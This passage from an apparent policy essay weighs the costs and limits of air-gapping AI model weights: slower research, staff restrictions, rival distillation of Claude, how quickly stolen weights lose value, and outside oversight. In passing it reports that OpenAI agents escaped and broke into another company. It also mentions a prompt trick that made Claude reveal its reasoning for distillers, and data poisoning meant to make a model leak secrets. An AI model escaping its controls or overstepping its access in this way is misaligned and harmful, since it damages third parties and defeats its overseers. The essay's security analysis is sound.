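| Main cost | Less output, especially images and detailed research data | A custom building and system, with slow changes and repairs | About 2% of speed at best, plus engineering work |
| Readiness | Usable now, though a very low cap requires redesigning the service | A proposal that still needs detailed design and prototypes | On sale now, without full protection against physical attacks |

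Of the three, only confidential computing can protect a large public service without severely restricting it, but it also depends the most on complicated commercial hardware and software. It is a sensible defense against criminals and dishonest cloud staff. There is much less reason to rely on it against a state that can bribe a technician or intercept a delivery of chips.

Developers can combine the methods. A company could run a TEE in a guarded building and put a hardware cap on the outgoing connection. An attacker who found a flaw in the TEE would still have to get the weights past the cap. With a cap sized for internal use, sending out the weights would take 545 days, or 136 if the attacker compressed them to a quarter of their size, which gives the company a good chance of discovering the theft. For a service producing 1 million tokens per second, it would take only 5.4 days, or 1.4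 with the same compression, so the company would have to notice the theft very quickly or reduce what the model may send out.

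## What would isolation cost an AI company, and what would it fail to protect?

Critics of air-gapping model weights argue that isolation would burden an AI company too heavily, mainly by slowing its research. They also argue that it would fail to protect much of what rivals want, because rivals can learn from a company's former staff and from its models' answers. Some of these objections apply to any air gap, while others apply mainly to building one now, before companies have the rooms, chips and software for it.

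### Slower research

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows software work. Anthropic has run real workloads in its prototype environments to measure the slowdown, but it hasn't released the figure. The public evidence therefore consists of expert judgment and testimony from people who have worked on air-gapped networks.

RAND consulted experts for its July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They disagreed sharply about security measures that would hurt productivity. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense in a particular company. RAND lists only one of its 20 participants as an expert in AI research, so the panel probably knew more about espionage than about how much the measures would slow an AI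 lab down.

One developer in an online debate is more hopeful about air-gapped work. He worked on an air-gapped network for about six years and knew such networks from the Israeli military. He calls the work annoying but doable, and says there are many ways to make it more comfortable. He thinks an AI company that took the project seriously could build a better isolated workplace than any the government could offer. He accepts that productivity would suffer but thinks the protection is worth it. His experience shows that programmers can work behind an air gap for years, but not how much productivity they lose.

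One reply to him was that a company gives up more by isolating its network as AI tools improve. An AI company can run its own coding assistant inside the network, but its staff may also rely on other companies' products, such as the AI code editor Cursor. Each supplier would have to agree to install its product inside, and the AI company would have to provide the machines to run it. Doing this for ten more products might be more trouble than the company would accept. The objection applies to RAND's proposals, which at the top two of five security levels ban AI coding assistants that run on outside machines.

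An assistant inside the network that can read all the company's code may reveal one team's secret methods to an employee on another team. RAND lists this as one way insights leak. The company would have to limit what the assistant can read for each user, which would also make it less helpful.

Delays may waste more money on idle chips than on salaries. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments and that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. A company with 1,000 researchers at that salary would lose $35 million a year if waiting for approvals wasted 10% of their time. If the company also spent $5 billion a year on chips for experiments, and the delays left 10% of them idle, it would lose another $500 million. It could keep many of those chips busy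 with a queue of approved experiments, but this wouldn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Recruitment, buildings and staff

RAND's rules for the top two security levels would change researchers' lives outside work. At the fourth level, the company restricts international travel, requires staff to report relationships, and reviews what they publish or post on social media. Staff can work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The fifth level bans remote work on the protected techniques and adds on-site living quarters. These rules protect knowledge as well as weights, so a company that wanted to isolate only its weights could be more lenient. The draft SL5 standard would still require everyone who uses the isolated network to work in a shielded room.

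Researchers who dislike such rules can leave. Epoch AI says the leading companies pay exorbitant sums for the best people and often poach them from each other. A company could make up for the restrictions with higher pay. A 20% raise for the 1,000 researchers above would cost $70 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of chips. But a raise won't help someone who can't pass the vetting, and it may not persuade someone who wants to publish or work from another city. There is no public estimate of how many would leave.

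Building costs are also uncertain. RAND says its top security level might require several hardened sites and that construction and accreditation could take years, but it gives no price. The Institute for Progress's figure of tens of billions of dollars was for a government program that included whole data centers, so it doesn't measure how much isolation would add to the cost of a data center that a company would build anyway.

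Guards are a smaller expense. A post staffed around the clock needs about five people, since a week has 168 hours and guards take holidays. Twenty posts would need 100 guards, who would cost $10 million a year at $100,000 each. A bigger problem may be that an isolated company can't expand quickly, because it can't simply rent another floor of an ordinary office building when it runs out of desks.

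### Rivals that don't isolate

If only one company isolates its research, it may fall behind its competitors. If isolation slowed its progress by 25%, it would make nine months of progress each year while its rivals made twelve, and a four-month lead would disappear in 16 months. With a 5% slowdown, the same lead would last more than six years. The case against isolation therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, and nobody has published a figure for it.

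Theft can also erase a company's lead. In an earlier example, an air gap cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, that 15-point reduction saves an average of 0.6 months of lead a year, the same amount a 5% slowdown would lose. On these invented figures, a company that cared only about staying ahead should refuse any air gap that slowed it by more than 5%.

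The calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, so society might want an air gap even if it slowed the company by 10% or 20%. A government could require all leading developers to isolate their models at once, which would slow domestic rivals together but not foreign ones.

A large company may be able to tolerate some delay. Epoch AI says that in 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete. Making researchers wait for approvals wouldn't erase a tenfold advantage in chips. Delay would matter more for an American company whose closest rival is another American company with just as many chips.

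### Knowledge that people carry out

Unlike weights, algorithmic insights can be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A limit on outgoing data is almost useless for protecting ideas, because they take up so little text. A 30-minute conversation at 150 words a minute contains 4,500 words, or about 27 KB. The 50 GB a month that RAND would let out of an isolated network could hold nearly 2 million such conversations, and even a covert channel running at 1 kbit/s could send one in under four minutes. A researcher who remembers an idea can also pass it on without using the network.

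RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights. Thirty-eight come from its earlier list for weights, and six are new:

- recruiting or questioning former employees
- drawing secrets out of staff in apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

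The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees, because doing so depends more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

To protect research insights, RAND mainly recommends dividing them among separate groups so that no employee knows all of them. At the second security level, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret groups. RAND says this division is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Protecting insights could therefore slow research more than an air gap around the weights would.

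These techniques are valuable. RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen technique can improve every model a rival builds afterward, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model.

A rival that learns a secret training technique still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. A criminal group could run stolen weights on rented chips, but it could do little with a method for training a frontier model except sell it. An air gap around weights can therefore be worthwhile even if every technique eventually leaks. RAND accepts that a company might protect its weights at the fourth of RAND's security levels and its insights only at the second.

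### Staff who change employer

Many ideas spread without theft. Researchers move between companies, and others use public information to work out how a new system must function. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

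One objection is that staff will take secrets to their next job. The developer with experience of military networks replied that people in the Israeli military protected the secrets on their air-gapped network because they understood why secrecy mattered, and that AI researchers could do the same. He claims only that this works well enough for governments that take security seriously.

The comparison has limits, because a soldier who reveals military secrets may go to prison, while an AI researcher can legally join a competitor that wants them partly for what they know. RAND adds that former employees may not realize which of their knowledge is secret. Agreements and exit interviews can make this clearer, but former employees will still remember which methods worked.

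Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of the computing power could catch up by copying ideas alone. Richer companies also learn from poorer ones by hiring their staff and reading their papers. A rival that has hired a few good researchers would still gain a great deal from stealing the weights.

### Distillation

A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widespread and legitimate, and says developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it secretly and against its terms of service. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

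Anthropic's later figures are much higher. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese developers and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators allegedly added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the results.

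Three US agencies accused China-based AI companies of the same practice in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Most of the detailed evidence comes from the American companies that complain of distillation. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way, and Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

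An air gap around a training site wouldn't stop outsiders from distilling a model unless the company also stopped offering it to the public, because distillers use the same service as paying customers. A cap on outbound data wouldn't help much either. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. A public service that produces 1 million tokens per second sends out that many in 67 minutes, so a distiller's share can easily go unnoticed among ordinary answers.

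A company that wants to keep its customers has to rely on controlling access. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the data taken by distillers by about 90% to 99%, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of legitimate cases. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the claim.

Even a large cut in the data distillers collect may leave enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what R1 required, and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion. Distillers can also switch to another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays anonymous claims that Anthropic's defenses pushed two of the firms toward OpenAI's latest model. No published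 technical evidence supports those claims.

Distillation gives a rival less than stealing the weights would. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found distillation in mainstream industrial use, but reported that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

Epoch AI's figures for R1 show that distillation can copy some abilities better than others. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on a difficult science test, where R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the original model's abilities, including those nobody thought to copy.

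Isolation therefore protects a model best if its developer has never released it, because rivals would then have to steal the weights or build an equivalent model.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

Even a perfect copy of the weights may not stay valuable for long. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model scored clearly higher on an index that combines many tests.

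Someone who stole the best public model in January could therefore have downloaded something similar for free in about May. A state would have little reason to risk exposing its spies for such a short advantage. A company may also only need to slow theft down, not make it impossible. With the outbound cap suited to internal use, a thief would need 545 days to copy 1 TB, and open-weight models would probably have caught up long before then.

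Epoch AI's estimate uses a lenient standard for catching up. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older closed one, the gap is six months. Epoch AI also thinks both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones, and companies sometimes don't release their best closed models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that closed models are generally more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

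Supporters of air-gapping most want to isolate unreleased research models, whose lead over open-weight models could be longer than any of these averages. If a model speeds up AI research, even a few months' lead could be decisive.

The gap in a particular dangerous ability may matter more than the average gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in an October 2026 entry. The British government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, an American government testing center, judged that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed models from US companies.

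Thieves could do a lot of damage in six months. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Thieves with an equally capable closed model could have started such attacks months earlier, when fewer defenders had such tools.

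As the same example shows, keeping older closed weights secret does little to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability once an open-weight model has it. A company could therefore isolate each new model until open-weight models matched its most dangerous abilities, then move it to a cheaper system. Better defenses against distillation might lengthen that period. If Chinese developers of open-weight models depend on answers from American models as heavily as the three agencies claim, cutting off their access would slow their progress, and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

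### Outside oversight

Isolation could also hide an AI company from people who should be watching it. One person replied to the developer's proposal that a focus on keeping algorithms secret would give companies an excuse to be less transparent, which could be quite harmful, but was unsure whether this outweighed the benefits. Ideally, a company would protect its algorithms and still publish what the public needs to know, but that is harder to communicate than a simple call for secrecy.

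The second level of RAND's scheme includes protection for whistleblowers, and the fourth has the company review what employees publish. A manager could use that review to remove trade secrets, but could also use it to suppress an embarrassing safety result by claiming it was a trade secret.

Outsiders would also have fewer chances to notice failures. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into another company in July 2026, so there was an outside victim. If agents misbehaved similarly on an air-gapped network, the only witnesses might be employees who had promised to keep the company's secrets.

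Outside evaluators could still inspect an air-gapped model. A company could vet a few of them and give them a terminal in a shielded room, as governments do when cleared inspectors examine secret programs. Their findings might fill only a few pages, which would easily fit under any cap on outgoing data. Deciding who controls the release of those findings is harder. If the company can block a report for security reasons, the evaluators aren't independent, so they would need the right to publish their conclusions even if the company objects.

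Isolation may also concentrate power. If only a few hundred vetted employees can use the most capable model, those employees and their managers decide what it does. Strict security might require help from national security agencies, which could give the government more influence over the model. RAND takes no position on whether spreading powerful AI techniques widely would be good for society, and calls the question highly contested.

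Theft wouldn't necessarily spread power more fairly, since a spy agency that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself. The worry about concentrated power is a better reason for outside control of an isolated laboratory than for leaving its weights poorly guarded.

### False confidence

A company might also adopt the SL5 label without gaining the protection it is meant to provide. In an online exchange about SL5, a former security specialist argued that documents defining security levels tend to treat security as the enforcement of rules. A company can enforce every rule perfectly and still be insecure because the rules are incomplete.

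He recalled telling organizations what they would have to do to get the protection they wanted. They often refused, installed something far weaker and pretended it was equivalent. He suspected that this was already happening in RAND's plan for weights, which allows a few outside connections to a "completely isolated network". He didn't dispute the need for isolation and tighter control of suppliers, but he didn't believe that any company would accept them.

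The person the former specialist was answering wanted security that would give a top-priority Chinese operation only a 10% to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years. The specialist thought no set of measures could achieve this for a file in regular use. He leaned toward preparing for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, because they would first have to admit that their defenses would probably fail.

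His evidence is personal experience, and a few bad clients don't show that every company would behave the same way. But the same pattern appeared at the Japanese headquarters whose staff ignored written rules on USB drives, and in Anthropic's supposedly sealed test environment that was online. The danger is greater if trusting the label leads managers to take more risks, such as training a more dangerous model or removing other defenses.

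A weak air gap can still be better than none if the company knows it is weak. RAND presents its security levels as a way to find weaknesses in security, and warns that they aren't a complete standard. A company could hire people to try to break into its actual network. It could also publish which connections the network allows, without revealing how it guards them. Outsiders could then judge whether "air-gapped" was accurate.

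### Any air gap, or an air gap now?

The objections differ in how much time and preparation could change them.

| Objection | Does it apply to any air gap? | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work more slowly without outside tools | Yes, though the size of the loss depends on the design | Better tools inside the network |
| Researchers reject the restrictions | Partly | Higher pay and secure offices near where they live |
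| The rooms, chips and vetted staff aren't ready | No, only to one built soon | Several years of preparation |
| Other companies get ahead | No, only if their research stays connected | A rule covering every leading developer |
| Ideas leave with people | Yes | Dividing up knowledge, which slows research further |
| Rivals distill the model | Yes, if the public can use it | Access controls, or keeping the model internal |
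| Outsiders can't see what happens inside | Yes, unless the company lets them in | Vetted evaluators with a right to publish |

The developer from the military networks concludes that companies should start before they need full protection, because preparation can reduce some of the drawbacks. For example, if employees object to losing the right to work from home, a company that starts early can let them continue while it tries out a secure office closer to where they live. If it waits until the threat is urgent, its security staff will be too busy to experiment and will ban working from home.

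An AI developer could start early by putting just one research team behind an air gap for six months, giving it the best tools available there, and comparing its progress with that of a similar connected team. The result would be rough, because no two research projects are equally hard, but it could distinguish a 5% slowdown from a 50% one. The company could publish the figure without revealing anything useful to a thief.
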